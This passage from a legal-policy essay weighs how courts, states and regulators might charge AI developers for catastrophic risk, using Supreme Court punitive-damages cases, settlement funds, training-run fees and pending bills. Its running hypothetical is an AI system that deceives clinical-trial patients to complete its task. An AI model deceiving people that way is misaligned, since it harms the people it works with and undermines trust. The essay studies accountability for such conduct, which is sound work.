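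The remedy is still rough. People who died of other causes before the fund did any good would receive nothing. The survivors would have no choice about the form of payment, whereas they could spend ten dollars in cash however they liked. Weinrib could also object that a project benefiting the whole world returns nothing to any particular person whose right the developer violated.

A speeding driver who narrowly misses a child can sensibly make amends by paying for a speed bump on the child's street. A speed bump across the city may be useful, but it does nothing for that child. Spending on AI safety looks most like repair when the original danger continues. If other companies have copied the faulty system, the same people remain at risk, and the fund can protect them by finding and correcting the copies. In *Miller*, the salt was still moving downstream and threatening other land when the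 judge ordered the cleanup. If the developer has already removed the danger completely, the fund provides a public service rather than making amends, though that service may be more valuable than anything else the money could buy.

### People abroad and people not yet born

About 96 per cent of the people endangered by the clinical-trial system live outside the United States. An American state that handed out cash would probably exclude them, whereas research that makes extinction less likely protects Peruvians as much as Americans. This advantage is smaller for lesser catastrophes. If the court had charged the developer for the risk of a worldwide attack on power grids, a fund that protected only American power stations would exclude most of the people who were endangered. The fund's rules should therefore require its projects to protect the same population that the court counted.

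Future people have a weaker claim under corrective justice. Someone born in 2100 was not alive during the clinical trial and would never have existed if the trial had led to extinction, so it is hard to explain how the developer could have wronged them. But if the court included the loss of future generations in the charge, spending the money only on people alive now would be odd. Spending it on prevention avoids much of this difficulty because prevention also helps people born later.

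The two groups could still disagree about when to spend the money. An endowment of 76 billion dollars could spend 4 per cent, or about 3 billion dollars, each year and might last indefinitely. But if most of the danger falls within the next few years, spending the money now would protect future people better than saving it, because their existence depends on the present generation surviving.

### What goes wrong when courts choose recipients

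Judges have long used a doctrine called cy pres, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible", to redirect charitable gifts whose original purpose has become impossible. American courts now also use it in class actions when members do not claim their shares or the shares are too small to be worth sending. Sending ten dollars to each of 8 billion people would be an extreme version of this problem.

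The arrangement can work reasonably well. Sharkey describes a settlement over about five million defective Toshiba computers in which a charity received only what was left after the owners who filed claims had been paid. In a case about vitamin price-fixing, a $38 million consumer fund went entirely to charities, public bodies and nonprofits, chosen to promote consumers' health and nutrition or otherwise serve the purposes of the lawsuit.

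In *Nachshin v. AOL* (2011), the choice of charities was much worse. AOL had put advertisements in its members' emails, and the likely damages were about three cents for each of more than 66 million members. The settlement instead gave money to charities, including a legal aid foundation and a youth club in Los Angeles. The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected it because the charities had nothing to do with email and most members lived outside Los Angeles. A near-miss fund that gave all its money to universities in one state would have a similar problem.

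A defendant may also gain influence over the fund. Facebook settled a privacy case for 9.5 million dollars. About 3 million covered legal fees and other costs, and most of the rest created a foundation to promote online privacy. Facebook's public policy director sat on the foundation's three-member board. The Supreme Court declined to review the settlement in 2013, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court might need to clarify the limits on such remedies. An AI developer would have even more to gain from a seat on a safety fund's board, where it could steer grants towards research it wanted and away from tests of its own systems.

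Courts can supervise a fund after creating it. In the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, a trial judge wanted an independent foundation to oversee projects for veterans and their families. An appeals court required the judge to supervise the program instead. Over ten years, the settlement paid $71.3 million through that program and $196.5 million in cash to about 52,000 people. That record suggests a court can run a fund of moderate size, but a judge would struggle to evaluate $76 billion of technical research.

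### Keeping the fund to its purpose

Giving the choice to a legislature does not solve the problem. The states received billions of dollars from their 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry, and two reports in 2001 found that they were spending only about 5 to 7 per cent of the money on tobacco programs. They had used some of the rest for highways, sidewalks and juvenile detention centers.

Ohio had put some of its money into a separate endowment for preventing tobacco use. Legal Newsline's *Cordray praises Ohio SC ruling* reports that the legislature later dissolved the agency responsible and redirected the money, keeping 40 million dollars for anti-smoking programs. Two former smokers were among those who sued, arguing that the money was in a protected trust. Ohio's supreme court ruled unanimously for the state. According to the Ohio Osteopathic Association's *Ohio Supreme Court Upholds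 Tobacco Fund Diversion*, Justice Pfeifer wrote the opinion. He had also written the decision creating the Dardinger fund.

Under the ruling, the money had belonged to the state all along. A legislature that wanted to protect an AI safety fund from its successors should therefore have developers pay an independent trust directly, so that the money never enters the state's accounts. The danger of an independent trust is that the public may not be able to see what it does. Ohio's supreme court ordered the foundation that manages opioid-settlement money in the state to release its records. The following month, Loveland Magazine reported that the state Senate's budget would exempt the foundation from demands for its records.

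Finding suitable trustees would also be difficult. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, observes that every program for reducing AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of that risk. The trustees would therefore need much the same expertise as the witnesses who estimated the catastrophic risk at trial. If those witnesses could later receive grants, they would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, while experts working for developers might have a reason to minimize it. The fund could bar witnesses from receiving money from an award they helped produce, but in a small field that might discourage the best researchers from testifying. The court might do better to appoint a few experts itself and pay them a fixed fee.

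Ordinary people could make some of the choices through quadratic funding, a method of matching donations that favors projects with many supporters. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If a hundred people each give one dollar, the project receives 10,000 dollars, whereas a project whose only donation is 100 dollars receives no matching money. The method could give people abroad some influence over a fund that exists partly because of the danger to them. But a developer that gave 10,000 employees a dollar each to donate could direct 100 million dollars to a project it favored. The fund would need to check donors carefully and limit the method to a small part of its budget.

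## Whether one lawsuit may measure damages by danger to others

How to divide the 80 billion dollars between patients, the state and a safety fund matters only if a court may award it. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids American states to take anyone's property without due process of law. In four cases between 1993 and 2007, the Supreme Court worked out how far that rule limits punitive damages. In the last, it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the lawsuit. If the same applies to endangering them, a court would have to strike out nearly all of the risk component, leaving no large award to divide.

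### *TXO* and the shot into a crowd

The patients' most helpful precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, a large oil and gas company, had agreed to pay Alliance 22 per cent of the revenue from wells on a tract in West Virginia. It then paid a coal company 6,000 dollars for a worthless deed to the same land, used the deed to cast doubt on Alliance's rights, and sued when Alliance would not renegotiate its royalties. The jury awarded Alliance 19,000 dollars for the cost of defending that lawsuit and 10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much.

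The Court upheld the award. Justice John Paul Stevens compared the 10 million dollars with what TXO's scheme would have cost its victims if it had worked, which was probably at least a million dollars and perhaps several million. He thought a court could also consider the possible harm to other victims if nobody deterred such behavior. He quoted the West Virginia court's example of a near miss, in which a man fires a gun wildly into a crowd, hits nobody and breaks a 10-dollar pair of glasses. A jury could award 10 dollars in compensation and thousands in punitive damages.

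For the clinical trial, the result depends on which potential harm a court counts. Stevens did not multiply the potential loss by the chance that TXO's plan would succeed. Under his approach, each patient's potential loss is a life, worth 10 million dollars, and an award of 800 million is about 80 times that. If a court multiplies by the one-in-a-million chance, the potential loss is ten dollars and the ratio stays at about 4,000 to 1. If it also counts everyone else's potential loss, without discounting it, the charge of 80 billion dollars looks small because extinction would cost a million times as much.

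Even in 1993 this was a weak precedent. TXO had set out to cheat Alliance, whereas the developer never planned to kill anyone. Only three justices joined the reasoning about potential harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted to uphold the award because the jury was probably responding to TXO's deliberate wrongdoing, and Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas thought the Constitution gave federal courts no power to decide whether such an award was too large.

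### *Gore* and the borders of a state

*BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996) concerned an Alabama doctor who bought a new BMW that the company had partly repainted without telling him. A jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's supreme court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court struck down the $2 million award. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the plaintiff's actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

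The Court also held that Alabama could not punish BMW for its lawful conduct in other states. Colby reads the decision as implicitly allowing a jury to punish harm to every victim inside the state. Most plaintiffs would have done well under that reading, but these patients would not. If they had sued in Iowa, the court could have counted ten dollars for each of about 3.2 million Iowans, or 32 million dollars. Each patient's share would be 320,000 dollars, only 1.6 times the compensation. In California, with about 39 million residents, each share would be 3.9 million dollars.

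A court in the developer's home state could reply that BMW made separate sales in separate states, while a company that releases a system from California endangers the whole world by a single act there. California might then claim the right to punish the company for all of that danger. But the Court was worried about one state imposing its policies on its neighbors, and an $80 billion charge could decide whether anyone in the other 49 states can use the system.

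### *State Farm* and the ratio

The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) began with a 1981 car accident in Utah. Curtis Campbell tried to pass six vans on a two-lane road, causing a crash that killed one driver and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for the policy limit of $50,000 and told Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. It lost at trial, and its lawyer then suggested that the Campbells put "for sale signs" on their property. State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment of $185,849, but the Campbells sued it for fraud and bad faith.

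The Campbells' lawyers showed the jury 20 years of State Farm's practices around the country, most of which had nothing to do with claims like theirs. The Utah courts ultimately awarded 1 million dollars in compensation and 145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award as excessive. It said few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and the limit may be lower when compensation is substantial. It suggested a punitive award of roughly 1 million dollars for the Campbells. The Court said higher ratios could be allowed where a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss.

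The table applies these ratios to the hundred patients, along with the four-to-one ratio that the Court had earlier described as close to the constitutional line. The last column gives the extinction risk that each total would correctly price, again valuing extinction at 80 quadrillion dollars.

| Ratio to compensation | Punitive damages for each patient | Total | Risk of extinction priced |
|---|---|---|---|
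| 1 to 1 | $200,000 | $20 million | 1 in 4 billion |
| 4 to 1 | $800,000 | $80 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 9 to 1 | $1.8 million | $180 million | About 1 in 440 million |
| 4,000 to 1 | $800 million | $80 billion | 1 in 1 million |

If the system had injured only one patient, a nine-to-one limit would allow 1.8 million dollars in total. Under the ratio rule, unlike Weil's formula, a developer owes less when its near miss hurts fewer people. The exception for small losses probably wouldn't help this patient, since 200,000 dollars is not small, but it might help a patient who lost only a taxi fare because the system deceived them.

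Some lower courts treat parts of the Supreme Court's *State Farm* opinion as dicta, remarks that were not needed to decide the case and so are not binding. The legal database Westlaw marks the opinion as "not followed as dicta" by a federal court in Pennsylvania in *Holmes v. American HomePatient* (September 2024). A judge who takes that view of the ratio might go above nine to one, as Posner did in the bedbug case, but 4,000 to 1 would be much harder to justify.

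The limit applied regardless of who would receive the money. The Campbells had promised 90 per cent of any verdict to the disabled driver and the dead driver's estate, so most of the 145 million dollars would have gone to victims of the accident.

### *Philip Morris* and harm to other smokers

Sharkey, writing soon after *State Farm*, thought the U.S. Supreme Court was mainly limiting punishment for conduct in other states, and that a state might still assess widespread harm within its own borders. The Court largely ruled that out in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007).

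Jesse Williams smoked Marlboros for most of his life and died of lung cancer. The jury found that Philip Morris had knowingly led him to believe that smoking was safe. His widow's lawyer asked the jurors to think about "how many other Jesse Williams" there had been in Oregon over 40 years. The judge refused to instruct them not to punish the company for injuries to other people. The jury awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages.

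The Court held, five to four, that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring non-parties. A jury may still consider danger to the public when it decides how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, and a plaintiff's lawyer may argue that conduct posed a grave risk even though it hurt nobody else. But the jury may not add a sum for other people. The Court also said that the only potential harm to be compared with an award is potential harm to the plaintiff, which removed the part of *TXO* that was most useful to the patients.

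The patients could therefore present all their evidence about extinction, and it might persuade a jury to award nine times their compensation instead of an equal amount. Under a nine-to-one limit, that would add at most 1.6 million dollars to each patient's award. The danger to 8 billion people could affect each award only within a range set by one person's side effects.

Justice Stevens dissented, writing of the majority's distinction that "this nuance eludes me." He thought a jury that raises an award because other people were hurt is punishing the defendant for hurting them. He compared the company to a murderer who deserves a heavier sentence because his bomb injured dozens of bystanders as well as killing its target. He has a point about ordinary juries, which choose a figure without explaining it. But the distinction is easy to apply to the near-miss charge. Weil's formula multiplies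 a probability by the value of everybody's lives, so no court could describe the result as a judgment about how badly the developer had treated one patient.

Oregon's split-recovery statute entitled the state to most of this award, and the majority applied its rule anyway. Stevens thought the state's share made the award more like a criminal punishment and so strengthened the case for counting harm to the public. No other justice joined his opinion.

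The Court did not decide whether a ratio of about 97 to 1 was too high, but the award survived. The Oregon court later upheld it again under a state procedural rule, and the Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal in 2009, according to SCOTUSblog's *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Williams*. No later Supreme Court decision appears to have relaxed the rule about non-parties.

### Fairness to the defendant

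The Court's main reason was that a defendant must have a chance to present every available defense. Philip Morris could have argued that another smoker knew cigarettes were dangerous or never believed its advertising, but it could not question people who were not in court. The Court also thought the jury would have to guess how many other victims there were and how badly each was hurt.

The first of these concerns is weaker in a near miss. A farmer in Peru did not agree to the risk of extinction or rely on anything the developer said, and the farmer's risk was the same as everyone else's. The developer therefore has no separate defense to raise against each of 8 billion people, and it can contest the probability of extinction in one trial with its own experts and records. A court that looked only at the reason for the rule might make an exception for risks that fall equally on everyone, although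 the language about potential harm to the plaintiff leaves little room for one.

The concern about guesswork is stronger. Researchers can estimate how many Oregonians smoking has killed, but they have no comparable data on extinction. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, predicts that courts' estimates under Weil's scheme would be ad hoc and highly variable. Weil tolerates errors that balance out across cases, but due process protects each defendant separately. If one jury overestimates the risk tenfold and charges a company 800 billion dollars, that company is no better off because another jury charged a different company 8 billion.

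Courts could also punish a developer repeatedly for the same conduct. In *State Farm*, the Court pointed out that one plaintiff's judgment does not normally bind other people, so they could also sue and win punitive damages. Weil's formula prevents this only if every court uses the same estimate of the total compensable harm. Suppose the hundred patients sue one after another, and each court counts only the injuries that patients have proved so far. The first patient would receive 80 billion dollars, the second 40 billion, the third about 27 billion, and so on. After the hundredth case, the developer would owe a total of about 415 billion dollars for an 80-billion-dollar risk.

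Setting the estimate in the first case would solve this if later courts accepted it. Huang suggests letting courts run the fixed part of repeated awards concurrently, as a prisoner may serve two sentences at once. Either method would also have to cover later incidents. If the same system cheated a bank's customers a year after the clinical trial, those customers could ask for a charge based on the same risk of extinction.

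The due-process complaint is separate from the windfall objection, although the two often appear together. It belongs to the developer and concerns what the developer pays. If the court sent all 80 billion dollars to a safety fund, nobody would receive a windfall, but the developer could still complain that the jury had charged it for danger to non-parties. An award of 1.8 million dollars to each patient might be constitutional and still include money that a critic thinks the patients have no right to.

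Both complaints apply to the cases that worried Sharkey, where one plaintiff collects what amounts to a class-action award. A procedure that properly brought the other people into the case could resolve both.

### A statute that sets the charge

Weil treats due process mainly as a question of notice. He told AXRP that the Supreme Court would have to accept punitive damages without malice or recklessness and agree that companies had been adequately warned. He thought these obstacles were "not totally insuperable" but unlikely to be overcome by court decisions alone. He suggested that a statute might give companies the notice the Court wants.

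Weil is right that notice matters. *State Farm* requires fair notice of both the conduct a state will punish and the severity of the penalty, and developers would learn more from a published formula than from most jury instructions. But advance notice does not let a developer answer the claims of people who are not in court, and it does not change the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Trout, citing Weil's own discussion of the problem, objects that the charge would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, might violate due process, and would require a change affecting all of tort law.

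An older case offers a better argument for a statute. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each, and Arkansas law let each collect a $75 penalty, more than 110 times the loss. The Supreme Court upheld the penalties, reasoning that a legislature may match a penalty to the wrong done to the public even if the injured passenger receives the money. A legislature that set a fixed charge for releasing an AI system with certain dangerous features could rely on that reasoning. Paying the charge into a public fund would make no constitutional difference, because the Court had already said the state could let a private person keep it.

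This argument has limits too. As Stevens recalled in *TXO*, the Court struck down penalties of 6,300 dollars in 1915 because a telephone company had acted in complete good faith when it adopted a rule to make subscribers pay on time. Weil would charge careful developers 80 billion dollars. A statute that applied only to reckless developers would be much safer from challenge, though it would give up part of his scheme. The legislature would also have to set the amount, because a jury estimating the probability of extinction would have the discretion that troubled the Court.

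A statute would also need to put a value on death. Weil explains that in almost every state, damages for a death cover losses to survivors and claims the victim already had, such as hospital bills, but not the value of the victim's life to the victim. A quick and painless extinction would leave no survivors and no bills. If punitive damages stand in for compensation that nobody will be able to claim later, they would logically be zero. Weil doubts that any court would apply the rule so literally, but he would like legislatures to change it.

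### Compensation and class actions

Sharkey's societal damages would not be called "punitive". *Philip Morris* concerns punishment, so a state could argue that compensating non-parties is different. Colby thinks the no-fault charge he allows would survive the decision for a similar reason.

A defendant needs a chance to answer absent claimants' claims just as much when a court is compensating them. Justice Stevens would have let the jury punish Philip Morris for harming other smokers, but he wrote that compensating those smokers in the widow's case might well violate due process, since nobody had offered evidence of what they had lost. Calling the damages compensatory instead of punitive would therefore lose the support of the justice who was most willing to count harm to the public.

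Where the money goes matters here, but paying the government could make the problem worse. If a court calculates a sum as compensation for endangered people and the state spends it on roads, it no longer looks like compensation. Paying into a fund that protects those people looks more like compensation, but the defendant still gets no hearing on their claims.

Sharkey's class action, which would begin after the first plaintiff had won, comes closer to doing that, because the defendant could challenge the evidence about other victims. It would work well for the New York strip searches and for the other deceived patients in the clinical trial.

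A class action on behalf of everyone else alive would not work. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people in its files as possible matches for suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the 6,332 class members whose reports the bureau had not sent to any business could not recover damages for that error in federal court, because the harm they had been at risk of had not occurred. State courts can adopt more generous rules about who may sue, but an Iowa court could hardly bind someone in Peru to its judgment, so the developer might face the same claim again abroad.

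A class action does not guarantee that a large award will survive, either. Sharkey notes that in 2003 a Florida appeals court struck down what was then the largest punitive award in history, $145 billion to a class of smokers.

### A civil penalty

A state could instead sue the developer for a civil penalty. The legislature would set the penalty for endangering the public, and an official would ask the court to impose it. The state would be enforcing its own law rather than the claims of people who are not in court, and there would be no compensatory award to compare the penalty with. The ban on excessive fines would still apply.

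The improvement comes from who brings the case and under what law. *Philip Morris* made clear that merely sending a jury's punitive award to the treasury does not achieve it. Even a state penalty would have to respect the limits on punishing conduct in other states.

A large civil penalty might also help private plaintiffs a little. Under *Gore*, courts compare punitive damages with the penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm*, the closest comparison was a $10,000 fine for fraud, which made the $145 million punitive award look arbitrary. If a legislature had set a penalty in the billions of dollars for releasing a dangerous system, a large punitive award would pass that comparison, but it would still have to satisfy the rules on ratios and non-parties.

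Trout would avoid the lawsuit by having developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the uninsurable risk. Developers would pay before anybody was hurt and whether or not they had done anything wrong, so the fee would look much more like a tax than a punishment, and the rule in *Philip Morris* would probably not apply.

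## Whether a private plaintiff is needed at all

A civil penalty or a fee on training runs would not give any plaintiff a windfall, because the government would collect the money. The main reason to keep a private plaintiff is that officials might otherwise miss the danger or fail to act on it.

### State civil penalties

State attorneys general already sue AI companies. In October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers. Similar cooperation would help states sue over a near miss, since eight states equally splitting a case that costs $20 million would pay $2.5 million each.

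Several states are suing OpenAI under state consumer-protection laws, according to Phillips's *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also complain about AI agents that hack computers. A state can often win a consumer-protection case without proving that the deception injured anyone, and its own law determines who receives the penalties.

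But these penalties usually depend on the number of violations, not on the size of the danger. If the penalty were $10,000 per violation, a developer that deceived a thousand patients would owe $10 million, whether its system endangered only those patients or everyone alive. At that rate, a company that misled eight million customers about a subscription could owe $80 billion without endangering anybody.

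California and New York have laws aimed at large AI developers. As Ramakrishnan explains, California requires these companies to publish their procedures for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. Those risks include a system acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York requires written safety protocols against similar dangers. As passed in 2025, California's law let the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation.

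These duties apply before a system injures anyone, but they penalize developers for breaking the rules, not for the danger that remains. A developer that published adequate procedures and followed them would owe nothing for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. One that broke them would owe at most 1/80,000 of the expected harm per violation.

A legislature could instead set the penalty at the full expected harm. The attorney general would present the same kind of expert evidence a patient would, and the court would not have to divide the total among plaintiffs. If the state had to wait for an injury before suing, the penalty would still need to rise as near misses became less likely. Letting the state sue as soon as it learned of the fault would reduce this problem.

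### A case divided between the patient and the state

In *Superbifurcation* (1998), Murphy proposed letting a private plaintiff start the case and the state finish it. The plaintiff would sue for compensation as usual and could also try to prove that the defendant had acted with malice or reckless disregard. A plaintiff who proved this would receive reasonable legal fees but no punitive damages. The attorney general could then bring one action for punitive damages, covering all the harm caused by the same course of misconduct in that state.

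The defendant could not dispute the facts that the plaintiff had already proved, and the jury could not award more than the attorney general requested. The attorney general's office would recover its costs from the award and pay the rest into the treasury.

In a near miss, this would spare the patients the cost of proving the catastrophic risk, because the state would hire the AI experts. A patient would only have to prove recklessness, which Murphy thinks is usually cheap because the compensation claim already requires investigating the defendant's conduct. But the legislature would have to extend Murphy's model statute to harms that the defendant risked but did not cause, and drop the recklessness requirement if it wanted to charge careful developers too.

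Murphy expected prosecutors to have time for these cases because punitive awards are rare. He cited a study of 45 large counties. In one year, juries in 13 of them awarded no punitive damages, and only five counties had more than ten awards. He conceded that politics would influence some prosecutors, but thought a plaintiff's financial interest would almost certainly influence every private request for punitive damages.

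His proposal has a serious weakness in a near miss, because the developer could pay the patient to settle before a verdict that would let the state collect. Suppose the system injured one patient, who has a one-in-five chance of proving recklessness, after which the state would certainly collect 80 billion dollars. The developer would gain by paying the patient anything up to about 16 billion to settle first. The patient could expect only compensation and legal fees at trial, so almost any large offer would be attractive. The settlement would again give the patient a windfall, and the public would receive nothing.

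Murphy foresaw that defendants would pay extra to avoid a finding of recklessness, and he counted this among the plaintiff's incentives to sue. That is reasonable when the extra payment is modest. Here the state would need the power to reject the settlement, or to sue without waiting for the patient to win. If it could sue without waiting, the patient's case would provide useful evidence but would no longer be a necessary first step.

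### A fee for each training run

Under Trout's proposal, developers would pay the fee to a government insurer for each training run above a threshold of "effective compute" (the amount of computation multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency). In return, the government would cover losses too large for private insurers. The government could not pay anyone after an extinction, as Trout acknowledges, so for that risk the fee would work only as a tax.

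For the clinical-trial system, an accurate fee would be 80 billion dollars. The developer would owe it whether or not a near miss occurred, so there would be no need to charge 800 billion to make up for near misses happening only one time in ten. The fee would also cover systems that might cause a catastrophe without warning, and Weil accepts that liability works poorly for those.

The difficulty is setting the fee. A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict that 10 per cent of them will put the risk at one in a million, but 30 per cent do, those 30 per cent earn a reward. People tend to treat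 their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so they have reason to expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate would mean a lower fee. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. That would help, but the survey can only measure what experts believe. If most of them make the same mistake, honest answers will produce the wrong fee.

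A fee based mainly on computation would also do little to reward care. Trout makes this criticism of the American program for nuclear power, which set fees by multiplying a plant's maximum output by fixed amounts, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely. Similarly, two AI developers that used the same amount of computation would pay about the same fee, even if one was more careful, unless the experts assessed each company's system separately.

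In an AXRP interview, Weil explains why he prefers liability for AI risks, although he used to campaign for a carbon tax. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whoever emits it, and tracing a particular injury to a particular ton is practically impossible. He expects that AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but that when one injures somebody, it will usually be possible to identify which one. He doubts that anyone can measure a system's risk accurately before release. If officials could, he says, they might simply decide whether to allow the system.

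The clinical trial incident would show that the system deceives people to complete a task. But Weil would let the jury use it only as evidence of what the developer should have known at the time, so his proposal's advantage over the fee is smaller than it first appears.

Weil's argument about taxes also concerns when to charge, not who should bring the case. An attorney general who sued after the same incident would have the same information as the patients' lawyers, so someone could accept the whole argument and still prefer a state penalty.

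### Making other developers share the cost

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other leading developers should cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computation and AI revenue. The money would go to the victims. Friedman hopes that developers would then watch each other, share safety tools and agree on common precautions.

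This would increase the amount available after a catastrophe. Suppose five developers have 50 billion dollars each. Together they could pay for another Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman says did 125 billion dollars of damage. But their 250 billion dollars would cover less than 2 per cent of the 16 trillion dollars that he cites as the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

The effect on incentives is weaker still for unlikely disasters. If the responsible company must spend everything it has before the others contribute, it loses the same 50 billion dollars as under ordinary liability. The other four could lose 200 billion between them, but if the chance of that is one in a million, their expected loss is only 200,000 dollars, which would hardly justify paying for one inspector. If the chance is one in a hundred, their expected loss is 2 billion, and they would have good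 reason to investigate.

Friedman's proposal could therefore raise the level at which a risk becomes uninsurable, but it would not charge for risks above that level. The same is true of compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) recommends a carefully designed mandate that encourages a specialized insurer, ideally one the developers own together, to cover catastrophic risks. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

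An insurer could inspect a developer, charge it more for careless practices or refuse to cover it. This would provide some of the deterrence expected from a private plaintiff, and would start before anybody was injured. But the insurer would have no reason to prevent the part of a loss above its policy limit, so it could not replace the near-miss charge.

### Dangers that developers choose not to investigate

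Both the near-miss charge and a penalty after an incident rely partly on evidence from inside the developer, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability discourages companies from producing that evidence. A company that tests its system and records the results may be able to show that it took reasonable care. But the plaintiff's lawyers can also use those records as evidence that the system caused the injury and that the company knew about the danger.

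Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test the products and report the results. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because so much of the expertise is inside a few companies. If they stop looking for a danger, there may be nobody else able to find it.

Suppose a developer could reasonably estimate the extinction risk at one in ten million without running a difficult test, but the test would show that the risk is one in a million. Skipping the test keeps the charge at 8 billion dollars instead of 80 billion, unless the court finds that the developer should have run it. A court may struggle to decide whether a developer should have run a new kind of test. Weil's rule that developers pay for what they should have known reduces the problem, but the developer could still save up to 72 billion dollars by skipping the test.

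Ramakrishnan thinks replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this and could make it worse. He gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish its system's internal parameters so that anyone can run it. If the company publishes them and a criminal uses the system in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which system was used. If the company had kept the system on its own computers, its records might have shown this. Liability can therefore encourage the more dangerous kind of release. Under negligence, the company must at least consider that a jury might find that choice unreasonable.

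The criticism also applies to public enforcement. A developer has as much reason to hide evidence from an attorney general as from a patient. Trout's fee would also give developers a reason to hide evidence if reporting a danger raised the company's own fee, although his method of calculating it is meant to avoid that.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that injured someone pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. The extra money could go to the plaintiff or to the government. He also suggests making directors personally liable in some cases after a catastrophe. In the example, the developer stands to save so much that any payment for failing to investigate would have to be large to matter.

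He doubts that changes to liability can fully correct these incentives. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give government officials or independent experts the power to check before anybody is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

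### Regulation before release

Regulation before release creates no windfall because it requires no large payment. Developers pay for tests and precautions, and the regulator blocks any system that fails them. This also addresses the problem of missing evidence, if the regulator can require tests and examine the results.

Weil objects that regulators may not know which tests or precautions to require. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system that stays safe however capable it becomes. Regulation can make companies adopt established precautions, but the prospect of paying for the remaining risk would also encourage them to invent better ones. This is a good reason to charge companies for risk as well as regulate them. If a regulator approved a system with a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction, 8 billion dollars of expected harm would still be unpaid for.

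It is a weaker reason to reject regulation, and Weil does not reject regulation entirely. He told AXRP that specific safety rules could be useful as long as they did not prevent people from suing. He also suggested that, instead of granting or refusing a license, a regulator could decide how much insurance a developer needs before releasing a system. The developer could then release the system only if an insurer would cover it at an affordable price.

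The alternatives differ in several ways:

| Method | Who pays | When | Main evidence | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss charge in a private suit | The developer | After an injury | Experts' estimates at trial | Patients, unless the law sends it elsewhere |
| State civil penalty | The developer | After a violation | The state's investigation | Usually the state |
| Case divided between patient and state | The developer | After a patient proves recklessness | The patient's proof, then the state's | The patient receives legal fees and the state receives the rest |
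| Fee for each training run | Developers above a threshold | Before any injury | A survey of experts | A government insurer, with revenue for safety research |
| Shared liability | The responsible developer, then the others | After a catastrophe | Actual losses and a formula for riskiness | Victims |
| Regulation before release | Developers, through the cost of complying | Before release | Tests and inspections | Nobody, apart from any fees or fines |

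### Current bills

The main proposals before legislators combine some of these methods, but none appears to include a charge like Weil's. The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies only after an actual catastrophe, so it would not cover the clinical trial. Under the bill, victims could sue individually or in class actions, and an attorney general could seek civil penalties. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, does not specify where those penalties would go.

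*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous systems. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced system. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations for testing.

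The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test systems even before the companies used them internally. This is close to what Ramakrishnan recommends, because a developer would find it harder to avoid learning about a danger if officials ran the tests. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders stopping a dangerous system would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

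The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their systems take against third parties. The deceived patients might qualify, since the developer never intended the system to act against them as it did. But a farmer in Peru whom the system only put at risk would not obviously qualify. Hashim and colleagues describe this as liability for what a system does to someone, not a charge for the catastrophe it might have caused. They do not mention putting any of the money into a fund.

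### When officials do not act

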